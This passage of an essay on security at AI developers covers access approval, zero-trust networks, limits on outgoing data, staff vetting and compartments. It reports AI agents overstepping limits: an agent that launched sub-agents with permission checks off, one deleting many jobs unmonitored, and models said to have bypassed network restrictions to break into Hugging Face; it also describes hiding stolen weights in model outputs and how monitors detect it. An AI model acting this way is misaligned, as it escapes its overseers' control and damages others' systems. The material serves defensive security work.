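The company loses little security by publishing the two-person rule, but if it also published the approvers' names, an attacker would know whom to deceive, bribe or threaten. Anthropic's May 2025 report lists coercion of employees among the attacks it considered. The list of approvers is about as hard to hide as the list of administrators.

A company can make the list of approvers less useful to an attacker without hiding it. Suppose 20 people may approve requests and the server picks one at random each time. An attacker who has bribed one of them has a 5 percent chance of reaching that person with any given request. Otherwise, an honest colleague sees a strange request and may report it. If the requester can choose the approver, one bribe is enough. Vetting the approvers also helps, though it can't rule out someone threatening them after they are hired.

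### Policies that are themselves sensitive

An access rule can itself reveal too much. If a folder is open only to "members of the bioweapons testing team", anyone who sees the rule learns that the team exists and that its members are worth approaching. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since about 2000.

In automated trust negotiation, which William Winsborough, Kent Seamons and Vicki Jones described, two computers that haven't yet established trust reveal their credentials a step at a time. For example, an outside tester may want to use a restricted model. The developer's server requires proof of a security clearance, but the tester doesn't want to show it to just any server. So the server first proves that it belongs to the developer, and the tester's computer then shows the clearance. The server can protect its rules in the same way, by revealing the sensitive ones only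 to someone who has already shown a less sensitive credential. If each side's rules require the other to go first, the negotiation fails. A stranger can also learn something from where the negotiation stops.

Jason Holt and colleagues proposed a more thorough method, hidden credentials, in 2003. Without stating its rule, the server encrypts the file with a public key calculated from a description, such as "employee 412, bioweapons testing". Only someone with the matching credential, issued by a trusted authority, can decrypt it. The file encrypted for holders of credential *a* is written E_a(file). The server can require both *a* and *b* by encrypting twice, as E_a(E_b(file)), or accept either one by sending both E_a(file) and E_b(file). Someone without the right credentials receives unreadable data and can't tell which description the server used.

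This design follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely, because the method is public and secret keys keep the policy hidden. But it suits confidential documents better than model weights. The server receives no indication of whether the recipient managed to read the file, which protects the recipient's privacy but would leave the most important entry out of the company's log. The authority that issues the credentials can produce any of them, so it is as valuable a target as the signing key. Encryption also can't stop staff from noticing which colleague approves their requests.

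### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's published controls resemble Anthropic's. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists encryption, multi-factor authentication (logging in with more than a password), multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights. Staff who only need to use an unreleased model go through an interface that limits how fast they can query it. In its programme for partner countries, OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access to its systems or models without its direct approval.

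Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version raised the protection required for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. The commentary supports the higher level but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

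Outsiders have found such documents hard to assess. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's main safety policy, objects that the security appendix consists mostly of principles such as "least privilege", and that nobody can tell from these how secure the company is. Critics can more easily dispute a specific description. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the corporate espionage teams Anthropic promised to withstand include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

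Anthropic's February 2026 report listed ten notable controls on model weights and, for public safety, removed part of the entry on second approval. The August edition also lists ten controls, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of it, found that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Withholding the caveats is sensible while Anthropic is still fixing the exceptions they describe, since those would help a thief most. But readers can't tell whether a missing caveat concerns a minor inconvenience or an account that skips the second approval.

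### Software agents with credentials

AI agents now write code, run experiments and manage computing clusters, and like human staff, they need credentials to do it. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security managers, warns that an agent takes every action under some identity and that the company has to know whose it is.

If each of the 1,500 employees runs ten agents, 16,500 people and agents could hold a secret. If an agent is as likely to leak a secret as a person, about 0.1 percent a year, a password that all of them shared for a year would almost certainly leak. A password that expired after an hour would have a 99.8 percent chance of staying secret, because 16,500 holders for an hour carry about the same risk as one holder for 1.9 years. Giving each agent its own credential would also limit the damage from any one leak.

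Agents can also follow outdated instructions that exempt them from access controls. The blog post on the August report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover any of these agents, so the company found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from running without permission checks.

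Two-party authorization gets harder to define when AI agents take part. If one copy of a model makes a request and another copy approves it, a trick that fools the first will probably fool the second. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly to less sensitive files. For access to weights, a company would be wise to require at least one human approver who has time to read the request.

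### What tighter access costs

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage accepts that giving fewer employees access to the weights makes it harder for some to contribute. A company that slowed its research by half, or annoyed its researchers until they left for a competitor, could not keep up.

The developers' recent experience supports him. OpenAI wrote that raising security in its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August 2026 many of its workloads were still on hold. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Both companies were doing much more than tightening access, so access control alone would be less disruptive. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also argues that some of its earlier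 commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

The time spent on access requests depends largely on how often people need the weights themselves. If 200 researchers each make two requests a week, and each request takes 20 minutes of the requester's and approver's combined time, the company loses 133 hours a week, or more than three full-time jobs. Brundage points out that almost no uses of a model, even by researchers, require direct access, since people can send the model questions or train it further through an interface. Anthropic was planning research tools of this kind in October 2024. If such tools removed 95 percent of the requests, the loss would fall to about seven hours a week, and approvers would see few enough requests to read them properly.

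The same approach doesn't work for algorithmic insights. A researcher can use a model without seeing its weights, but can't improve a training method without knowing what it is. Brundage suspects that protecting most of these insights would cost too much, because anyone who knows one can remember it and explain it to someone else in a sentence or two.

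## Network layouts at AI developers

A network map shows which machines a company has, what each one does and how they connect. It is a poor key, meaning a secret that security depends on, mainly because a company needs months or years to change the network it describes. The damage from a leaked map depends on what an intruder can do once inside the network.

### From walls to checks

In a perimeter network, a firewall separates the company's machines from the internet, and the machines behind it mostly trust one another. Ward (2014) wrote in *BeyondCorp*, an introduction to Google's replacement for this design, that virtually every company used firewalls this way and that an attacker who got past them had relatively easy access to the internal network.

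Suppose an intruder has taken over a laptop in such a network. One of the network's 2,000 servers holds the model weights, and each server the intruder probes has a 0.5 percent chance of setting off an alarm. An intruder who searches in random order reaches the right server unnoticed about 10 percent of the time. One who has a map of the network goes straight there and succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. The map is almost as useful as a password, and the company can't change the layout for months.

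A zero-trust network gives no credit for being inside. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) concentrates on protecting resources, such as individual files and services, instead of stretches of network. A request goes through the following steps:

1. The user's machine contacts an enforcement point, which stands in front of the resource and blocks everything by default.
2. The enforcement point passes the request to a program called the policy engine.
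3. The policy engine checks who is asking, what condition their device is in and whether the rules for that resource allow the request.
4. If they do, the enforcement point opens a protected connection to that one resource, for that session only.
5. The company monitors the connection and can cut it off. A request for a different resource starts again at the first step.

Google had already built a network like this. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) explain in *BeyondCorp*, a later paper in the same series, that Google treats its internal network as completely untrusted, like the internet. A user's access tier depends on who they are, which device they are using and the device's current state. A laptop that has missed a security update might lose access to sensitive applications until someone updates it, whether it is in the office or a café.

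Now suppose that all 2,000 servers make such checks, and that the intruder has a 2 percent chance of passing the check that guards the weights. The map raises the intruder's chance of success from 0.2 to 2 percent. Success is still ten times as likely with the map, but the increase is about two percentage points instead of ninety.

NIST advises planners to assume an attacker is already on the network, which is close to Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system. But it does not advise them to publish the layout. It advises companies to protect network diagrams, configuration files and stored monitoring data, which can help an attacker choose targets.

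Zero trust also creates new targets. Anyone who controls the policy engine can approve any request, much like a thief who has the signing key from the last section. The engine also needs an up-to-date inventory of users and devices, which may be a better map of the company's systems than any it had before.

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it rejects operations on sensitive resources when they come from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. This is meant to prevent a thief from using stolen credentials on their own machines. An attacker who knows which locations are approved still has to gain access to one of them.

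AI developers can't yet apply zero trust everywhere. The chips that train a model exchange data over very fast dedicated links, called accelerator fabrics. According to a review of data centre standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, these links have no points where anyone can inspect traffic or enforce rules. The inside of a training cluster is therefore still something like a perimeter network, and a map of it is more useful to a thief than a map of a zero-trust network would be.

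### Who knows the network best

In January 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks, gave a talk on how to defend against state hackers (Joyce, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*). He said that in many cases "we know networks better than the people who designed and run them" (The Register, 2016). He called this knowledge the key to his unit's success and warned the audience not to assume that any flaw was too small for an attacker to notice (Fortune, 2016).

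Joyce gave no figures, and the head of a hacking unit may exaggerate its abilities. But there is good reason to believe him, because intruders study the network that actually exists, including forgotten test machines, rather than the one its designers meant to build. In August 2026 Anthropic described a third-party test environment that had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Anyone relying on the intended layout would have missed this connection, but an intruder who tried it would have found that it worked.

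Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins, reports in *M-Trends 2026* that intruders in 2025 had spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. That was up from 11 days in 2024 but far below the 146 days of 2015. For espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers, however, the median was 122 days. Mandiant attributes the long stays partly to intruders who hide in edge devices, the equipment at the border of a network, which often lacks standard monitoring.

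These figures cover only detected intrusions, so the true medians are probably longer. They also don't measure how much each intruder learned. But four months is plenty of time to map a network well, and a company that needs a year to rearrange its network can't make that map useless before the intruder has a chance to use it. Hiding the official diagram therefore mainly slows down people who have not yet got in.

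### Wikimedia's public configuration

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published most of its server configuration since 2011. It uses Puppet, a program that reads text files describing how each server should be set up and then changes the server to match. The Wikimedia Foundation (2011) explained that its staff had spent a few weeks moving private and sensitive material to a private repository, which only staff and volunteers with full control of the servers can open. The public files refer to entries in the private ones, so anyone reusing the public files has to fill in the missing entries. The Foundation thought this would be fairly easy because the private repository contained little.

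This applies Kerckhoffs's division to an organization, with the system in one repository and the keys in another. The Foundation has also kept the number of secrets small.

The Wikimedia Foundation was still using the public repository daily in December 2025. It listed changes its engineers had made only hours earlier, including one that prepared future backup machines for reinstallation. Most companies would consider such details part of the network map and keep them private. The Foundation publishes them while running a large network, with sites that serve more than half a billion people a month.

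The Foundation published both to share knowledge and to run its servers like a software project, in which people propose changes and others check them. Wikimedia's engineering guide, *Puppet coding*, still tells engineers to make configuration changes through Puppet so that colleagues can review them. This eases the shortage of reviewers that makes publication less useful to a single company, because people read Wikimedia's files to change them, and some will notice mistakes as they do so.

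The arrangement depends on every contributor putting secrets in the right place. If one change in 10,000 included a password by mistake, and the engineers made 10,000 changes a year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 63 percent. Deleting the password would not help, because the repository keeps every earlier version of each file. The engineers could replace the password in minutes, but a company that regretted publishing its network layout could not replace the layout that quickly.

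It is hard to tell how much the published files help attackers, because attackers who study them have no reason to say so. Wikimedia also has less to lose than an AI developer because anyone may copy Wikipedia, and its many volunteers would make the layout difficult to hide. Wikimedia's example is better evidence that a large organization can keep its passwords separate from its configuration for many years, which is the harder task for most companies.

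### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are in one respect easier to guard than most secrets, because the files are very large. In 2024 Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggested capping the total amount of data that can leave the servers. If the cap were low enough, an attacker who fully controlled the servers couldn't get the weights out, but ordinary users would still receive their answers. Anthropic has since made such limits part of its security, as MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes.

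A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying *S* terabytes at *r* bits a second takes

8 × 10¹² × S / r seconds.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 46 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 15 months |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years | 13 years |

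Mandiant's figures on how long intrusions last suggest that the limit has to be low. At 10 megabits a second, a thief could copy one terabyte within the 14 days that a typical intrusion lasts. At 1 megabit a second, the copy would take 93 days, which is still short enough for a spy who stayed for 122. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse copy could first shrink the weights by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which would reduce the 93 days to 23.

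The limit has to apply to the total traffic through all the exits. If a thousand servers may each send 10 megabits a second, a thief who controls all of them can still take a terabyte in 13 minutes.

A developer can't set the limit below what its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers a service that sends its users a terabyte of text a day. Without compression, the limit would have to be high enough for a thief to take a one-terabyte model in a day. Compressing the text with a language model makes it about five times smaller, so the limit can be lowered until the theft would take five days. Adapting the language model to chatbot conversations raises that to ten days. These are worst cases, because the thief would have to replace every user's answers with model weights, and the users would complain.

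### Publishing the limit and publishing the alarm

A thief who knows the bandwidth limit can't send data any faster, but one who knows the alarm threshold can stay just below it. Suppose the limit is 10 megabits a second, and an alarm goes off when unexplained traffic averages more than 2 megabits a second over a day. A thief who doesn't know about the alarm and uses the full limit will set it off on the first day. One who knows the threshold can send 1.9 megabits a second and finish copying a terabyte in 49 days. One who guesses cautiously and sends 0.5 will need 185 days. If the threshold is hidden, the thief is therefore either caught or delayed by several months.

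The company could instead track the running total of unexplained traffic. If an alarm went off at 50 gigabytes, however slowly the data left, even a thief who knew the rule would get only 5 percent of a terabyte before triggering it. But ordinary traffic also includes small amounts that nobody can explain, and over the months these would add up and cause false alarms.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a method for detecting stolen data that a hijacked server hides in its choice of words. Warr works at Anthropic. A company can't block this kind of theft completely because the server has to answer its users. But the company can run the same prompt on a trusted server, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), and compare the answers. Small numerical differences between machines cause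 some innocent mismatches, so the method adds up the evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent if normal traffic stays like the sample used for calibration.

In simulations with four models, the method caught every thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Thieves who could reconstruct the seed did much better, and the ones among them who leaked data slowly often went undetected through all 250 answers. The method is public, but it works far better while the seed is secret, so the seed is close to a key in Kerckhoffs's sense.

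Slow leaks are a much smaller threat to weights than to other secrets. At 0.02 bits per token (a word or part of a word), a thief would need 400 trillion tokens to send a terabyte of weights, but only 6,400 to send a 128-bit key. Limits on outgoing data also do not protect algorithmic insights, since RAND points out that these can leak through a conversation or a screen that others can see.

### What developers have built

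Anthropic has never published its limit on outgoing data, so outsiders can do the arithmetic for any assumed limit but can't check which row of the table applies. In May 2025 it called its controls on outgoing data "preliminary" and hoped eventually to make the limits so low that a thief would struggle to take the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of its network. The February 2026 report said only that the controls made stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still listed the control, although it may be one of the six whose caveats Anthropic redacted.

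Anthropic found that to install the controls, it first had to understand how data was flowing out of its systems, which also improved its ability to detect intruders. This partly answers Joyce, since the company had to study its real network rather than the one in its plans.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining such limits with a rule that a server may send a message only in reply to a request. An attacker who controlled the server would then need an accomplice outside to request each piece of the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that the theft fails even if nobody notices the attempt. It lets each developer set the limit, because the right number depends on the size of the model and on who might want to steal it.

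The most drastic option is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted this would be feasible within one or two years. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The number of services known to be affected later rose to four. The models had bypassed network restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said that tests of such models may need air-gapped environments. By October Anthropic had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. It had concentrated on measuring how much this would reduce productivity and had done less about physical security.

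An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so a thief who learns its layout still has no connection to use. This protection doesn't depend on keeping the layout secret, although it relies on a perimeter and so may look like a step back from zero trust.

### What should stay secret

Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. It also omitted several simple ways to disable its monitoring from its August report, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. Anthropic gives the full roadmap to its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and every full-time employee. Secrets that so many people know are unlikely to last for years, so redaction works best for facts that will soon be out of date.

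A list of unpatched machines shows an intruder exactly which machines to attack, but it loses its value as they are patched. Speed matters because, by Mandiant's estimate, attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before the manufacturer releases a patch. A company can't list flaws it doesn't know about, so it also needs defences that work when a machine has an unknown flaw.

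Maintenance windows expire even faster. In a talk reported by Wired, Joyce warned about suppliers who ask a company to open its network for a weekend so they can fix something remotely. State hackers wait for such openings, however brief. The company should keep the date secret, but giving the supplier a temporary credential for only the machine that needs fixing would protect it better, because an attacker who learned the date would gain very little.

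Physical routes vary more in how long they are useful to an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues propose using encrypted disks to move files between sites when the files are too large for the outgoing limit, and the route of each delivery matters only until the disks arrive. A buried cable's route stays the same for decades, and construction crews have to know it to avoid digging through the cable. Encryption prevents anyone who taps the cable from reading the data, and a second cable on a different route keeps the data centre connected if someone cuts the first. Keeping both routes off public maps is still worthwhile because it makes cutting both cables at once harder.

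## Hiring, vetting and what staff know

An engineer still knows how the training code works after the company cancels their password. Staff are part of the system because the company relies on their habits and judgement, and they also know many of its secrets.

A programme for managing this risk usually has five parts. Screening checks people before the company hires them. Need-to-know limits each person to the information their job requires. Separation of duties divides a dangerous task so that nobody can complete it alone. Monitoring looks for misuse by people who already have access. Departure procedures end access to accounts and recover devices and documents when someone leaves. Baran expected spies among cleared staff, and a company that agrees with him will design the other four parts to work even though screening sometimes fails.

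### Public rules and private files

The US government publishes the criteria it uses to decide who may see classified information. Since 2017 its agencies have applied the same 13 guidelines, set out in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, on topics including debts, foreign contacts, drug use, criminal conduct and past carelessness with protected information. Each guideline lists facts that count against an applicant and facts that can offset them. For example, large unpaid debts count against an applicant, but less so if a medical emergency caused them and the applicant is repaying them.

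The rules for people who work with nuclear weapons and materials are public too. Federal regulations describe the US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, which requires a yearly review by the supervisor, a medical and psychological assessment, and drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor who has reason to doubt someone's reliability must remove that person from sensitive work at once.

Individual vetting files stay private because a leak can do lasting harm to the people in them. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks for much of the government, disclosed that intruders had taken records on 21.5 million people. The theft did not compromise the vetting criteria, which were already public. But the people in the files could not change their relatives, past debts or fingerprints, so these files are among the hardest government secrets to replace once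 stolen.

An AI company could divide its own programme along similar lines.

| Part | Can be public | Should stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The criteria, and how to appeal | Applicants' files |
| Need-to-know | The rule that access follows the job | Who works on which sensitive project |
| Separation of duties | Which tasks need two people | Who will perform tonight's task |
| Monitoring | That the company logs and reviews access | Alarm thresholds and open investigations |
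| Departure | The exit checklist | What a particular leaver knew |

Publishing the middle column also lets outsiders object to a bad rule. In May 2024, after journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped exit agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing the company.

### A key ceremony in public

The best example of an open personnel procedure comes from the domain name system. Its root key lets computers check that entries at the top of the internet's address directory are genuine. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the key. Its IANA staff use the key about four times a year in one of two guarded rooms, in California and Virginia, with members of the internet community present as witnesses. One witness describes the arrangement in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

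The root key signs working keys, which Verisign, the company that maintains the top of the directory, uses from day to day. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out what happens:

1. Staff write a script with every participant's steps. They also calculate a fingerprint of Verisign's request, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it with Verisign by phone or another separate channel.
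2. The ceremony administrator, who runs the event, enters the room with an internal witness. Neither may be there alone.
3. One safe controller opens the safe that holds the signing device. Another opens a second safe, which holds the credentials for activating it. Nobody may serve in both roles.
4. At least three crypto officers, who are volunteers from outside ICANN and Verisign, open their deposit boxes in the second safe. Each box needs the officer's own key and the administrator's key.
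5. The officers use their credentials to activate the device, which never connects to a network.
6. The team loads the request from a portable drive. Either a Verisign representative reads out the fingerprint, or the software checks that the request follows from the previous one.
7. The device signs. The signatures cover about 90 days in nine slots, and each is valid for 21 days so that they overlap.
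8. The team switches off the device, seals it and the credentials in tamper-evident bags, and returns everything to the safes before anyone leaves.

A signing ceremony needs at least nine people. For the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) includes the script, an annotated copy, footage from three cameras, the logs and the signing computer's operating system. For the August ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate for the destruction of two old signing devices. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* publicly lists the key holders' names and countries.

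The root key remains secret, as do the safe combinations and the codes for programming the alarms and door controls. The officers store their physical keys between ceremonies. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) forbids public tours of the rooms unless a manager makes an exception.

Most of these secrets are easy to replace. When a safe controller leaves, a colleague or successor sets a new combination. If a crypto officer leaves, or someone may have copied the officer's key, IANA changes the lock or moves the contents to another box. The root key takes much longer to replace. In 2025, a crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, was already telling network operators to check that their systems recognized the new root key before the switch in October 2026.

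Publishing the officers' names does little harm because each officer can do little alone. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance in a year of getting any one officer's key, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least three of the seven is about 0.003 percent, and the attacker would still have to get into the safes. Requiring all seven would be safer but hard to organize. If each officer can attend 80 percent of the time, all seven will turn up for only 21 percent of ceremonies, while at least three will turn up for 99.5 percent.

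The LACNIC author also wrote that one ceremony was the first in two years to follow its script without exceptions. Small deviations are evidently common, even in a procedure that takes an afternoon and has been public for years. The administrator consults the internal witness before deciding how to handle each deviation. IANA publishes the annotated script, so outsiders can judge whether the decision was reasonable.

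A crypto officer doesn't need to know anything secret, so one who resigns has nothing useful once IANA has changed the lock. But researchers at an AI company work with secrets all day, and they will remember much of what they learned after they leave.

### Rehearsing for the vetting

Applicants who know the vetting criteria can prepare for them. Sometimes this reduces the risk, as when someone pays off their debts before applying and so becomes harder to bribe. It does harm when applicants learn to hide a risk without removing it, for instance by practising answers about foreign contacts.

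Suppose that ten of a company's applicants secretly work for a foreign government, and that an interview catches 80 percent of such applicants if they don't know the questions but only 30 percent if they do. If the questions leak, the company catches three of the ten instead of eight. If the company also checks with former employers, and that check catches 60 percent whether or not the applicants expect it, the company catches about nine of the ten when the questions are secret and seven when they are not. A company that relies on evidence applicants can't easily fake therefore loses less by publishing its criteria.

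Secrecy helps even less against a state that plans ahead. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes "candidate placement", in which an adversary trains its own agents and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. States that do this on a large scale can draw on people they trained long before they chose a target. Such an agent may have no debts, no criminal record and excellent references. A company can keep its vetting questions secret, but it should assume that some agents will pass.

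Staff lists are about as hard to hide as the list of approvers. IANA can safely publish its key holders' names, but an AI company may have one researcher who knows a whole training method. A recruiter who learns that researcher's name knows exactly whom to approach. Dividing the knowledge among several people would help more than removing the name from the company website.

### A stolen credential and a departed researcher

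If a thief steals a researcher's login, the company can cancel it, and the thief gets nothing beyond what he has already copied. A researcher who resigns can return the laptop, lose every account and still explain the company's best training method to a new employer, who can also ask follow-up questions, including which experiments failed.

The company may have a confidentiality agreement, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realize that something they know is proprietary. Someone who has spent three years on training methods can't easily separate the employer's secrets from their own skill. In California, where many AI developers are based, the law also voids most agreements barring staff from joining a competitor.

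The experts whom RAND consulted pointed out that some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. One of their examples was the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that modern language models are built on. An insight can be worth more than a stolen model, because whoever gets it can apply it to several generations of models. But it is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineers, so a thief without these may have to sell it to someone who has them.

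Know-how does go out of date. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, methods that are *t* months old need

2^(t/8)

times as much computing power as current ones. A researcher who waited a year before starting a new job would bring methods that needed about 2.8 times as much, and after two years the factor would be 8. Paying departing researchers to stay at home for a while can therefore protect a company to some extent. The figure is an average, however. Some insights are valuable for only a few weeks, while others last for years, and the company can't choose which ones a departing researcher remembers.

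### Thefts, departures and poaching

Hiding personnel practices would have made little difference in most of the recent cases at AI developers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a US indictment from February 2025 as an example of the risk from former employees. Prosecutors said the defendant, a Google engineer, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account over about a year. He had pasted material into a note-taking program and turned the notes into PDFs before uploading them. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google had hired him about three years before the uploads began, so secret hiring criteria would probably not have helped. Secrecy about monitoring might have helped, since copying the material into notes first suggests he was trying to avoid a check he knew or guessed was there.

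In August 2025 the AI developer xAI sued a former engineer, alleging he copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. If the allegation is true, he already had access to the files and knew how the company worked, so hiding its practices from outsiders would not have stopped him. A strict exit procedure would also have come too late, because he allegedly took the files before he resigned. Limiting how much any one engineer could copy might have worked, even if he knew the limit.

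A company can hire away a rival's staff without stealing any information. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for its new superintelligence laboratory, reportedly with very large pay packages. Hiding staff lists would have done little to prevent this, since leading researchers sign their papers and know one another. The former employers could offer more money or better work, or make sure that no one person knew everything.

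The contractors who got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026 exploited a flaw in an outside platform. Keeping Anthropic's own vetting rules secret would have made no difference, although asking who vetted the contractors might have helped.

These four cases are a small sample of those that became public, so they exclude spies who were never caught. They suggest that companies should worry most about insiders who already know the rules.

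### Compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights. The experts thought even amateurs could use some of these, including approaches through former employees, because they depend more on the company's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. Careless talk at conferences and social events was another of the experts' major worries.

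A company can't keep all its insights on a few guarded servers, as it can with model weights, so RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalization, which means dividing the insights into separate groups and controlling what passes between them. The report sets out five cumulative levels that parallel SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Main measures for staff |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary account security, with no compartments |
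| 2 | Need-to-know within teams, security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Formal compartments with codewords and their own confidentiality agreements, screening of new staff, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Two people to open the most sensitive material, travel limits, disclosure of risky relationships, review of publications, compulsory holidays |
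| 5 | Government-style clearance, no remote work, one compartment per person for the most sensitive work, possibly housing on site |

The compulsory holidays are an old precaution against fraud. When someone else takes over a job for two weeks, they may notice something its usual holder was hiding.

RAND illustrates the levels with an imaginary company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how well the method works with different kinds of data. At a company with no safeguards, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the training team's leader sends her only a summary of what she needs. At level 3, someone cleared for the training compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer.

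By level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the method. Her request goes through an administrative office, two researchers write the summary, and a security officer reviews it. The summary then reaches her on a removable drive, under a two-person rule.

Anyone can read these rules on RAND's website, but knowing them wouldn't get a spy into the training compartment. The company still has to hide what each codeword stands for and who belongs to each compartment. Compartments also limit what a successful spy can take. If a company divides its insights equally among five compartments and each employee can enter only one, one spy can take at most a fifth of them.

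AI tools can undo this separation. A coding assistant with access to the company's entire codebase may suggest one team's secret method to a programmer on another team who isn't allowed to see it. The company therefore has to apply need-to-know limits to its AI tools as well as its staff.

### Locked rooms and locked-down laptops

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose borrowing two more measures from fields such as aerospace, nuclear energy and intelligence. The first is a secure reading room with a guarded entrance, where visitors hand in their phones and bags, and walls that block sound and radio signals. The second is a laptop with no USB ports or printer connection. It does little more than log the user in and display what is running on the company's servers.

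Their examples are leaks by people a developer had chosen to trust. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked earlier, a week after its announcement, while Meta was gradually releasing it to researchers. A developer could respond by only letting outsiders send questions to a model, but Volkov and colleagues argue that auditors can't do their job properly that way. Auditors could instead examine the model's weights in a secure room, without being able to take them away.

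The proposal protects weights much better than insights. A locked-down laptop leaves a thief with only a screen to read and a keyboard to type on. At ten characters a second, copying a terabyte by hand would take more than 3,000 years. Copying a two-page description of a training method would take about ten minutes, and a good researcher could remember it instead.

Volkov and colleagues expect secure rooms to be good value if developers put them in universities and cities with many AI researchers. But they leave open how much working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity, suggesting anything from 20 percent to a factor of ten. That range is too wide to settle whether a company should ask its own researchers to work in such rooms every day.

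### What compartments cost

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the first two levels impose little burden, the third begins to constrain daily work, and the fourth and fifth would change how a company operates. The experts they consulted mostly agreed about these burdens but disagreed about whether the extra security justified them. Those from traditional cybersecurity sometimes doubted the need for soundproof rooms and shielding, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states.

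Compartments cut off useful conversations along with dangerous ones. Splitting a large staff into ten isolated groups, as in Quist's example, also separates about nine in ten of the pairs who might have solved a problem together. Most of those pairs would never have talked anyway, so the real loss is smaller, but nobody can know in advance which conversations would have mattered. And if the training method has a side effect Dr. Chen has never heard of, she won't know to request a summary of it.

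Restricting what staff know also weakens internal criticism. An employee who thinks a new method is unsafe may be unable to see the test results that would confirm it, and colleagues who could check the claim may not have permission to discuss it. RAND includes whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, but describes it as a channel for reporting security concerns, such as abuses by insiders. Someone worried about the safety of a model also needs a channel they can use without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

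A company could give a few reviewers access to every compartment and let any employee bring concerns to them. Those reviewers would then be the most valuable people for a spy to recruit, and RAND's level 5 would forbid the arrangement for the most sensitive compartments. A company that adopts level 5 has to decide whether it is more afraid of a spy who sees everything or of a serious mistake that nobody can see. Below level 5, a small, carefully vetted review group is probably worth the risk.

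## Random checks and decoys that survive being known

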